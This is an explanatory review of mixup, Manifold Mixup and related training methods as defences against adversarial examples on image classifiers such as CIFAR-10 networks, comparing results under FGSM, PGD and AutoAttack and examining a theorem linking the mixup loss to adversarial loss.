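# Mixup and interpolation training as defences against adversarial examples

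## What are mixup and adversarial examples, and why might one help with the other?

Mixup is a method of training neural networks on weighted averages of pairs of examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) proposed the training method and reported that it makes image classifiers harder to fool with such examples.

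Most of the research since then uses image classifiers and a few shared datasets. The most common is CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. A network receives each photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers, with three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network turns this list into ten probabilities, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest probability.

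### The mixup rule

A loss function measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. Standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss on the unmodified training examples. Zhang and colleagues objected that ERM measures the loss only at the training points. A network with enough parameters can memorise those points and still behave erratically a short distance away.

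Mixup trains on points in between instead:

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two random training images, and yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, each a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is redrawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution as training goes on. In practice, the programmer blends a batch of images with a shuffled copy of itself, which takes a few lines of code and almost no extra computing time.

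Suppose xᵢ shows a cat, xⱼ shows a dog and λ = 0.7. If a colour value is 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture (on the usual 0–255 scale), it is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170 in the blend. The same calculation gives the other 3,071 values. The result looks like a cat with a faint dog laid over it, and its label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, the loss is −0.7 ln p(cat) − 0.3 ln p(dog). It is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts 70% cat and 30% dog. Predicting 99% cat and 1% dog gives a loss of 1.39, so training discourages confident predictions on blends.

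The number α sets the strength of the blending. As α approaches 0, nearly every λ falls close to 0 or 1, so the blends are almost identical to the original images and mixup becomes ERM. At α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As α goes to infinity, λ approaches 0.5 and the network trains only on equal averages of two images. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, values from 0.1 to 0.4 worked best and large values made the network underfit.

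They mainly wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, and mixup does that. In their tests of the method's parts on CIFAR-10, the best mixup setting reached 95.8% accuracy, against 94.8% for ERM. Accuracy stayed at 94.8% when they blended the images but gave each blend only the label of the image with more weight, and also when they blended only images of the same class. The benefit seems to come from teaching the network how its answer should change as the input moves from one class to another.

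### Adversarial examples and how to find them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the first account of adversarial examples in deep networks. The researchers searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%.

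Researchers compare defences under a fixed perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255 (about 0.031) per pixel value on a 0–1 scale. They then measure a model's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

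Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that hurts:

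x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

They explain the large effect of such a small change as the sum of many tiny effects. For a linear score with n weights of average size m, FGSM moves the score by εmn, because every tiny change pushes it the same way. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. If the weights are all of similar size, changes of the same magnitude with random signs mostly cancel and typically move the score by less than 2m.

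FGSM takes one step and assumes that the gradient at the original image holds good across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption and takes many small steps, with a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

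where η is the step size and Π is the projection. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. After each step, the projection clips any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and it also keeps values within the valid range for an image. One PGD step of size ε from the unmodified image is simply FGSM. I-FGSM, an early form of PGD that Zhang and colleagues used, repeats the FGSM step from the unmodified image without the random start.

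Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that a model that withstands PGD would also withstand any other attack that relies on gradients alone. This holds only if PGD finds the adversarial examples that exist, and Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that it can miss them when its step size or loss is badly chosen.

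Gradient masking occurs when a network seems robust because attacks that follow its gradients fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. Croce and Hein demonstrated it on a CIFAR-10 network whose outputs were so extreme that the computed gradient was exactly zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the outputs by a constant was enough to make the PGD attack far more effective.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein meant AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that it is still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended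 models.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this with FGSM: on handwritten digits it raised one network's accuracy against that same attack from 10.6% to 82.1%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside. For a given image x with label y, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ within the budget can cause. E averages this worst-case loss over the data, and training seeks the network weights θ that minimise this average, which is the outer minimum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses PGD to approximate it. The training program attacks each batch with PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the resulting adversarial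 examples. It has to run a new attack for the next batch because the weights have changed.

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per batch needs about eleven gradient computations per update, where standard training needs one. It also tends to lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, from 2018 to 2024, with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. The strongest of the 98 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255; the averages are 87.49% and 53.44%. Mixup adds almost no computation and raises clean accuracy, so even a moderate gain in robustness from it would be worthwhile.

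### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

The budget limits how an attacker can change an image, but not what the attacker knows about the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate parts of a threat model, the list of assumptions under which a defence is meant to work. A robust accuracy figure means little without both, because the same model at the same budget of 8/255 can score high or low depending on what the attacker knows.

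A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients directly. Someone without that access can still use a transfer attack, computing adversarial examples on another model and trying them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that this works to a degree even between networks of different design. Examples computed on one small digit classifier reduced a second one's accuracy to about 80%, while larger random noise left it at 100%. Transfer attacks can also work despite gradient masking, since they never use the target's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), examples from a substitute model reduced the accuracy of a network trained against small perturbations to as low as 28.75%.

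Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. An oblivious attacker may have the model's full weights but computes the attack as if the defence were absent, for instance by ignoring a step that cleans up the image before classification. Carlini and colleagues call this the "zero-knowledge" setting and see no justification for studying it, because any defence should at least withstand such an attack. An adaptive attacker knows exactly how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it.

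In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The inventors of nearly all these defences had already done some adaptive evaluation. No single attack strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A good AutoAttack score therefore doesn't establish that a defence is robust, especially if the defence is unusual.

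For plain mixup, the difference between an oblivious and an adaptive attacker is small. After training, the whole defence is in the network's weights, so a white-box PGD attack on the network already targets all of it. An adaptive attacker could still try a different loss or more steps. The difference is large for methods that blend the test image with other images at prediction time, because an attack can easily leave out the blending step.

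### Why linear behaviour between images might help

Zhang and colleagues expected mixup to help because the label of a blend changes in proportion to λ. The network should therefore learn to change its answer steadily between the cat and the dog, without jumping suddenly or predicting an unrelated class such as "truck". Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, gives a testable version of this prediction: along the path between two examples, the network's score for the mixed label should vary roughly linearly with λ, and gradients should be smoother.

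Smaller gradients should make a model less vulnerable. For a small change δ to the input, the loss rises by about δ · ∇ₓL. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the largest rise an attacker can get is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and FGSM achieves this. To this approximation, halving the gradient halves the largest possible rise in loss. Experiments in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) support this, showing a one-to-one relationship between average gradient size and adversarial vulnerability.

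Zhang and colleagues tested the first part of the argument on CIFAR-10. At points between random pairs of training images, the mixup network had smaller gradients than the ERM network and less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image. They described the effect as a penalty on the gradient "along the most plausible directions", such as those towards other training points.

According to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), any two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 0.031 can therefore move at most 15% of the way from one training image straight towards another of a different class. If mixup training worked perfectly, the network would be linear along that line, and its probability for the right class would fall from 100% to about 85% at worst. The network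 would still give the right answer, but an attacker has no reason to move in that direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues, moreover, had blamed linearity itself for adversarial examples, which sounds like the opposite of the mixup argument. The two can both be right, because the slope of a function matters here more than its straightness. A network can change gently along the line from a cat to a dog and steeply along some pattern of tiny pixel changes that resembles neither. (The linear explanation is itself in dispute: in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), networks turned out to be less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones.)

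Mixup may miss the steep directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that, for small networks, training on data confined to a flat subspace leaves large gradients at right angles to it. Blending two points in such a subspace gives another point in the same subspace, so mixup would add no training example that could flatten those gradients. Attacks seem to follow these perpendicular directions, at least in a toy setting. On the artificial data in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), nearly all FGSM perturbations pointed within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the data. Real photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, so neither result settles the matter for CIFAR-10.

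Mixup's benefits carry over to some changes that it never trains on. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports this for certain smooth natural corruptions of images, and Zhang and colleagues measured a gain against FGSM. Unlike natural corruptions, however, FGSM and PGD perturbations are chosen to do harm, by following the gradient in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The question is whether flattening the loss along the lines between training images also flattens it in the directions that an attacker uses.

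## How much robustness does ordinary mixup training give?

Mixup on its own makes a network much harder to fool with a single gradient step. But a mixup network fails on nearly every image when the attack takes ten or twenty steps within the same perturbation budget, just as a standard network does, and in some experiments it does slightly worse than the standard network.

### One step and ten steps on ImageNet

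Zhang and colleagues ran the first test on ImageNet. They trained three copies of ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, two with ERM and one with mixup. They used two attacks, FGSM and a ten-step I-FGSM, which could each change every colour value by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale. They ran each attack as a white-box attack and as a transfer attack from the first ERM network to the other two.

The table gives the resulting accuracies. Top-1 accuracy is how often the network's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is how often the correct class is among the five it rates most probable.

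| Attack | ERM, top-1 | Mixup, top-1 | ERM, top-5 | Mixup, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 9.3% | 24.8% | 36.9% | 50.9% |
| White-box I-FGSM | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| Transfer FGSM | 43.0% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 82.6% |
| Transfer I-FGSM | 42.7% | 59.1% | 81.9% | 88.2% |

The paper's claim that mixup makes the network 2.7 times more robust comes from white-box FGSM, where accuracy was 24.8% with mixup and 9.3% with ERM. Zhang and colleagues present this as a comparison of errors, but it is a ratio of accuracies, and the error rate fell by only about a sixth. Such ratios mean little when accuracy is close to zero. Under I-FGSM, for example, the mixup network would count as four times more robust than the ERM network because it classifies 4 images in 1,000 correctly instead of 1.

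Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither network withstands white-box I-FGSM. The mixup network has lower top-5 accuracy under this attack, at 4.2% against 6.6%. They conclude that mixup networks are significantly more robust in both white-box and transfer settings, but the white-box part of that conclusion depends on the FGSM results.

The transfer results look better for mixup, since the gain is larger with ten steps than with one. But the adversarial examples were made on an ERM network, and they may transfer better to networks with the same training. The ten-step examples fooled a second ERM network about as often as the one-step examples did but fooled the mixup network less often, as one would expect if the extra steps fitted the examples more closely to ERM networks. An attacker who suspected mixup could train a mixup network as the source, which Zhang and colleagues did not try.

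An image can survive a transfer attack and still have an adversarial example nearby. The mixup network classified 59.1% of images correctly under the ten-step transfer attack, but only 0.4% under the ten-step white-box attack with the same budget. Nearly all the images that survived the transfer attack therefore had a successful perturbation that the attacker failed to find.

### A one-step score above adversarial training

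*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) moves the blending inside the network. For each batch, the training program picks a layer at random and runs two sets of images through the network up to that layer. It averages the two sets of internal values with weight λ, passes the average through the remaining layers and compares the output with the averaged label. Always picking the input layer gives ordinary mixup, which Verma and colleagues call input mixup. On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, a small residual network reached 95.2% accuracy with neither method, 96.2% with input mixup and 97.1% with Manifold Mixup.

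They then attacked the networks with white-box FGSM. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 36.32% without mixing, 71.51% with input mixup and 77.50% with Manifold Mixup. For comparison, they quoted 56.10% for an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. On this measure, input mixup beat training on PGD examples by about 15 points, although it takes only a few lines of code and adds almost no training time.

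FGSM accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because FGSM tries only one point within the budget. How close the two are depends on the network. For the adversarially trained network they were fairly close, since a 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy only from 56.1% to 45.8%. But FGSM may be an unusually poor attack on a network that scores higher despite never being trained on adversarial examples, so the higher score is a reason to doubt the measure.

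The comparison was also inexact because the 56.10% came from a different paper and a wider network, and Verma and colleagues did not state the budget for their own attack. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the order was reversed, with 56.98% for input mixup, 65.91% for Manifold Mixup and 72.80% for adversarial training.

Verma and colleagues did not expect their method to resist attacks that can move an input in any direction, because it considers only the directions between examples. They also reported that it "did not significantly improve robustness" against PGD, but did not give the accuracies.

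They checked for gradient masking by running PGD for 200 steps with no limit on perturbation size. Accuracy fell to 1% for input mixup and 0% for Manifold Mixup, and they took this as evidence that masking was not the main cause of their FGSM results. The check would expose a network whose gradients are so uninformative that even an unlimited attack fails, but it does not show whether FGSM's single large step misses adversarial examples that several smaller steps would find within the normal limit.

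### The same networks under seven and twenty steps

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) reported the missing PGD figures in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*. They mainly studied mixing combined with adversarial training, but they also tested networks trained with mixing alone. They used a small residual network, PreActResNet18, and a much wider one, WideResNet, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The attack budget was 8/255, with PGD steps of 2/255. All figures are accuracies under white-box attack.

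| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Standard | 95.57% | 43.08% | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| | Mixup | 96.75% | 67.37% | 7.25% | 0.73% |
| | Manifold Mixup | 96.85% | 61.59% | 10.23% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | Standard | 94.12% | 21.89% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| | Mixup | 95.58% | 61.68% | 2.52% | 0.12% |
| | Manifold Mixup | 95.90% | 62.43% | 11.50% | 2.20% |
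| SVHN, WideResNet | Standard | 96.93% | 60.64% | 6.00% | 1.41% |
| | Mixup | 97.41% | 73.07% | 9.82% | 1.22% |
| | Manifold Mixup | 97.54% | 70.26% | 22.51% | 5.23% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | Standard | 96.53% | 49.27% | 3.63% | 1.39% |
| | Mixup | 97.09% | 68.09% | 1.57% | 0.05% |
| | Manifold Mixup | 97.34% | 70.14% | 27.53% | 6.00% |

On CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy under FGSM by 24 points for the wide network and 40 points for the small one. Under 20-step PGD, the standard networks classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly, while the wide mixup network classified about 73 correctly and the small one about 12.

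The one-step ranking is misleading when mixup is compared with adversarial training. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained WideResNet had 58.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, nine points below the mixup network. Under 20-step PGD it had 45.13%, 44 points above the mixup network, which the attack defeated almost every time.

On SVHN, mixup did not improve accuracy against the 20-step attack. The wide network scored 1.22% with mixup and 1.41% without, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Mixup lowered the small network's accuracy from 1.39% to 0.05%, which is more than that variation, and also lowered it under the seven-step attack. These differences matter little in practice because all of these networks have close to zero accuracy, but they show that mixup does not always give even a small benefit.

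Manifold Mixup did best against the seven-step attack, with 27.53% accuracy on SVHN in the small network. Its accuracy fell to 6.00% at twenty steps. Given such a steep drop, a longer attack would probably reduce it further.

The FGSM scores also vary a good deal between the two papers. On CIFAR-10, with the same type of small network, Verma and colleagues reported 71.51% with input mixup and 36.32% without it, while Lamb and colleagues reported 61.68% and 21.89%. Verma and colleagues trained for 1,200 passes through the data and Lamb and colleagues for 200, and the attack budgets may also have differed.

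### Can mixup make a network less robust?

In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues, and later Lamb and colleagues, also trained the networks on randomly cropped images and, except on SVHN, on mirrored ones. These simple changes, known as classical data augmentation, have been standard practice for years and may themselves affect robustness.

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), by Hamid Eghbal-zadeh and other researchers in Linz, tested mixup separately from other kinds of augmentation. The researchers trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 with classical augmentation, mixup, or artificial images from a generative model. The probability of augmenting each training image ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They trained each version three times and attacked it with PGD, using 10 and 100 steps and several perturbation budgets.

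Mixup networks had the lowest accuracy under every attack, and their accuracy fell further as the researchers blended a larger share of the training images. Mixup still improved accuracy on unmodified images. The gap between the methods was widest under the weaker attacks and narrowed under the stronger ones because all the networks failed.

The researchers also tested the networks without using gradients. They drew 1,000 random points at a fixed distance from each test image and counted how often the predicted class changed. It changed most often for mixup networks, particularly at high augmentation probabilities. This test is much weaker than an attack, but gradient masking cannot distort it, and its results agree with those from PGD.

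This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The Linz group suggests the results differ because Zhang and colleagues had combined mixup with classical augmentation. The difference in attacks matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues found their large white-box gain under FGSM, whereas the Linz group used only PGD.

Four years later, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation directly in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using mixup, Manifold Mixup and three other recent methods. They tested each method alone and with classical augmentation, at ten augmentation probabilities.

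Mixup alone again reduced robustness substantially, and more so at higher augmentation probabilities. It also slightly reduced clean accuracy, unlike in the 2020 study. Networks trained with both mixup and classical augmentation were somewhat more robust than networks trained with no augmentation, and the augmentation probability mattered much less. The later paper therefore narrows the earlier finding to cases where mixup is the only augmentation.

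Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that mixup and similar methods improve robustness only in combination with classical augmentation. That conclusion may overstate mixup's benefit, because their summary rates classical augmentation alone as a significant improvement over no augmentation, but classical augmentation plus mixup as only a slight one. Adding mixup may therefore have reduced the benefit of the crops and flips. The comparison is not exact, because they fixed the probability of classical augmentation at 0.5 in the combined networks.

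They also looked for a cause. Earlier research had produced images containing "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right class well but mean nothing to a person. One of these images was the closest match in their comparison for 53% of blended images, against 13% of images with classical changes. But the figure was only 9% for images with both mixup and classical changes, and the networks trained on them were apparently less robust than those trained with classical changes alone, so closeness to non-robust features can't be the whole explanation.

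All these differences appear only at very small budgets. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues show their main results at 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which they chose because it was just large enough to separate the networks. At 8/255, with 100 PGD steps, the networks classified almost no CIFAR-10 images correctly, with or without mixup.

### The strongest claim on the other side

*Self-Progressing Robust Training* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports high accuracy under long PGD attacks for SPROUT, a method that includes mixup and generates no adversarial examples in training. For each batch, SPROUT adds random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, then blends pairs of noisy images by mixup. Finally, it replaces the labels with softer ones that it adjusts as training proceeds.

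The third change is the new one. SPROUT draws each label at random from

Dirichlet((1 − α)y + αβ)

where y is the ordinary or blended label, α is 0.01 and β is a list of adjustable numbers, one per class. A Dirichlet distribution produces random lists of positive numbers that add up to 1, so each draw can serve as a set of class probabilities. After each batch, the program changes the network's weights to lower the loss and changes β to raise it. Like adversarial training, this is a min-max problem, but the opponent alters the labels instead of the images. It needs only one extra gradient computation per batch. Ten passes through CIFAR-10 took 272 seconds for VGG-16, an older 16-layer network, against 147 for standard training and 1,327 for adversarial training.

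At a budget of 0.03, Cheng and colleagues compared SPROUT with adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the network's predictions for an image and its adversarial version.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 80.32% | 36.63% | 36.29% | 36.01% |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 84.85% | 38.81% | 38.21% | 37.95% |
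| VGG-16, SPROUT | 89.15% | 62.24% | 58.93% | 57.90% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.91% | 45.32% | 45.02% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.23% | 56.13% | 55.96% |
| Wide ResNet, SPROUT | 90.56% | 66.23% | 64.58% | 64.30% |

These results are much stronger evidence of robustness than a gain under FGSM, because the attacks were long and ten random restarts of the 100-step attack made almost no difference. If the wide network's true robust accuracy were 64.30%, it would be about 11 points above the average of the 98 RobustBench models.

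SPROUT's accuracy on VGG-16 fell by 4.3 points when the PGD attack went from 20 steps to 200, while adversarial training's fell by 0.6. PGD was apparently still finding new adversarial examples late in the attack, so a better attack might find many more.

Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking with a transfer attack from a standard network, and SPROUT had the highest accuracy, at 86.28% on VGG-16. But the attack was too weak to be much of a test. It lowered every defended network's accuracy by less than three points, including that of the adversarially trained VGG-16, which lost more than 40 points under white-box PGD. On ImageNet, SPROUT had 35.04% accuracy at about 4/255, against 2.12% for standard training. There the attacker had to push each image towards one randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any mistake, so the figure can't be compared with the 0.4%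 that Zhang and colleagues measured for mixup.

Cheng and colleagues did not report results under AutoAttack, which would be a more convincing test than PGD. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 defended classifiers from 35 papers, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases. SPROUT's PGD figures are upper limits on its robust accuracy, and its lead over adversarial training could shrink or disappear under a stronger attack.

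Even taken at face value, SPROUT says little in favour of ordinary mixup. Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-16 with each part of the method separately and in combination:

| Parts used | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.76% | 0.08% |
| Noise | 12.44% | 9.46% |
| Adjusted labels | 29.64% | 9.77% |
| Mixup and adjusted labels | 17.53% | 7.97% |
| Mixup and noise | 41.88% | 40.29% |
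| Noise and adjusted labels | 55.27% | 53.79% |
| All three (SPROUT) | 62.64% | 58.93% |

Mixup alone had 0.08% accuracy after 100 steps, no better than the 0.1% of standard training. Adding mixup to the adjusted labels lowered accuracy. Adding it to noise raised accuracy from 9.46% to 40.29%, and adding it to noise and adjusted labels together raised accuracy from 53.79% to 58.93%. Cheng and colleagues describe SPROUT's accuracy as close to the sum of its parts, but after 100 steps the accuracies of the three parts alone add up to only about 19%. Most of the reported effect comes from combining the parts, particularly from combining noise with another part.

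One possible reason is that noise moves training images in every direction, including directions that mixup never reaches. Or the combination may make PGD less effective at finding adversarial examples without removing them. These experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

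## Why does the gain hold against one gradient step and fail against many?

Mixup tends to flatten the loss around training images in some directions, which can be enough to make FGSM's single step fail. But PGD corrects its direction at each step, and mixup has little influence on the loss at most of the points PGD can reach.

Part of this account rests on a proof by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, that the mixup loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss under a small attack. (Linjun Zhang, the first author, is not the Hongyi Zhang who led the original mixup paper.) Their approximation helps explain the gain against FGSM, but it removes any difference between FGSM and PGD.

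### Mixup as moving images while keeping their labels

The proof covers two classes, with y = 0 or y = 1. The network gives each image a single score f(x) and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. Its probability for class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), and the loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy:

L = ln(1 + e^(f(x))) − y · f(x)

The label y appears in this formula only as a multiplier, so the loss for a blend labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog is 0.7 times the loss with the label "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss with "dog". Across all pairs, every image appears in both positions, so we can regroup the terms by label. On average, mixup is therefore the same as moving each image part of the way towards a random other image while keeping its original label.

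Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019) had already proved this equivalence in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*. The name "directional adversarial training" is a little misleading, because the direction is random. Adversarial training also moves an image and keeps its label, but it searches for the direction that raises the loss most.

The regrouping gives more weight to small movements, since a blend that is mostly cat counts mostly towards the cat. It changes the distribution of λ from Beta(α, α) to Beta(α + 1, α). At α = 1, images move one third of the way towards the other image on average, and a quarter of them move more than halfway. At α = 0.2, which is in the range that worked best on ImageNet, the average is one seventh of the way.

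### The penalties in the mixup loss

Let a = 1 − λ be the fraction of the way that an image xᵢ moves, and let r be the image it moves towards. Zhang, Deng and colleagues expand the loss at the new point as a Taylor series around xᵢ. They keep the terms in a and a² and collect everything else in a remainder:

mixup loss = standard loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + remainder

R₁ = E[a] · mean of (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) · (x̄ − xᵢ)

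R₂ = ½ E[a²] · mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) (∇f(xᵢ) · (r − xᵢ))²

R₃ = ½ E[a²] · mean of (pᵢ − yᵢ) (r − xᵢ)ᵀ ∇²f(xᵢ) (r − xᵢ)

Here x̄ is the average training image and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. At α = 1, E[a] is 1/3 and E[a²] is 1/6.

- R₁ depends on the slope of the score from each image towards the average image. It has more weight where the predicted probability is far from the label.
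- R₂ penalises the squared slope towards other training images, and has most weight where the network is undecided between the classes.
- R₃ depends on the curvature of the score in the directions of other training images.

To check that the remainder is small, Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on "two moons", an artificial set of two-dimensional points. They trained each model once with the exact mixup loss and once with the approximation, and the loss curves were close. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about photographs with 3,072 dimensions.

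### The theorem

Now suppose an attacker may move an image by a distance of at most η in any direction. This is the ordinary straight-line distance, not the per-pixel limit used so far. To second order, the highest loss the attacker can cause is

L + η |p − y| ‖∇f‖ + ½ η² p(1 − p) ‖∇f‖²

where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. The factors |p − y| and p(1 − p) also appear in R₁ and R₂, which makes a comparison possible. It needs three conditions:

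- The average training image is zero, which subtracting the average from every image achieves.
- The network classifies every training image correctly.
- The network is built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and has no constant (bias) terms. Such a network is linear in a small region around almost every image. Its second derivative there is zero, so R₃ disappears, and f(x) = ∇f(x) · x.

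Under these conditions R₁ becomes E[a] times the mean of |pᵢ − yᵢ| · |f(xᵢ)|. This equals the η term of the adversarial loss if each image has its own radius,

ηᵢ = E[a] · ‖xᵢ‖ · |cos(∇f(xᵢ), xᵢ)|

where the cosine measures how closely the gradient lines up with the image itself. With the same radius, R₂ is at least as large as the η² term. The theorem follows: the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the average approximate adversarial loss with these radii. (The published version replaces ‖xᵢ‖ with a lower bound that holds for all images, which makes the radii slightly smaller.)

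Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that minimising the mixup loss also keeps the adversarial loss small, and that this explains mixup's robustness to FGSM. They restrict the claim to small attacks, "which tend to be single-step attacks", and leave PGD to future work. A later version of their theorem covers mixing during adversarial training.

### How large is the radius?

Since f(x) = ∇f(x) · x, the radius can also be written as

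ηᵢ = E[a] · |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖

For a linear model, |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. At α = 1, the radius is at most a third of that distance, so the theorem limits how much a linear model's loss can rise within a region where no attack can change the prediction.

The inequality also holds for every network that meets the conditions, however it was trained. A network from standard training whose boundary runs very close to the images satisfies it with a tiny radius. Explaining a gain in robustness would also require showing that mixup makes the radius larger, which the theorem does not do.

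Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured the cosine for 100 randomly generated points in ten dimensions, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. During training, the smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.061, and the cosine for several points ended above 0.8. For logistic regression, they also proved, under further assumptions, that the radius has a lower limit that does not shrink as the training set grows.

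Suppose pixel values in CIFAR-10 images typically differ from the average image by 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. By a rough calculation, at α = 1 the cosine between the gradient and the image would have to be about 0.38 for the radius to cover every perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.02. A trained network's gradient is not random with respect to the image, so the true value could be much higher, but the paper reports no measurement on photographs.

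A gradient penalty in the loss does not always produce a smaller gradient, either. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) analyses linear regression with squared loss. At α = 1, the mixup loss is two thirds of the standard loss, plus a term that the standard solution also minimises. Mixup therefore leaves the best model unchanged, along with its gradient and adversarial examples. The mixup loss still includes the gradient penalty, but averaging the labels offsets it.

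This result does not carry over directly to the logistic loss in the theorem. For classification, *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) finds that mixup can produce larger margins between the classes than standard training, but that for some models and datasets the two generalise equally well.

### Where the approximation breaks down

In the theorem's approximation, the most harmful perturbation of a given length points along the gradient at the original image. One full-size step in that direction is therefore the best possible attack, and more steps cannot improve on it, so the theorem cannot explain why mixup networks do so much better under FGSM than under PGD.

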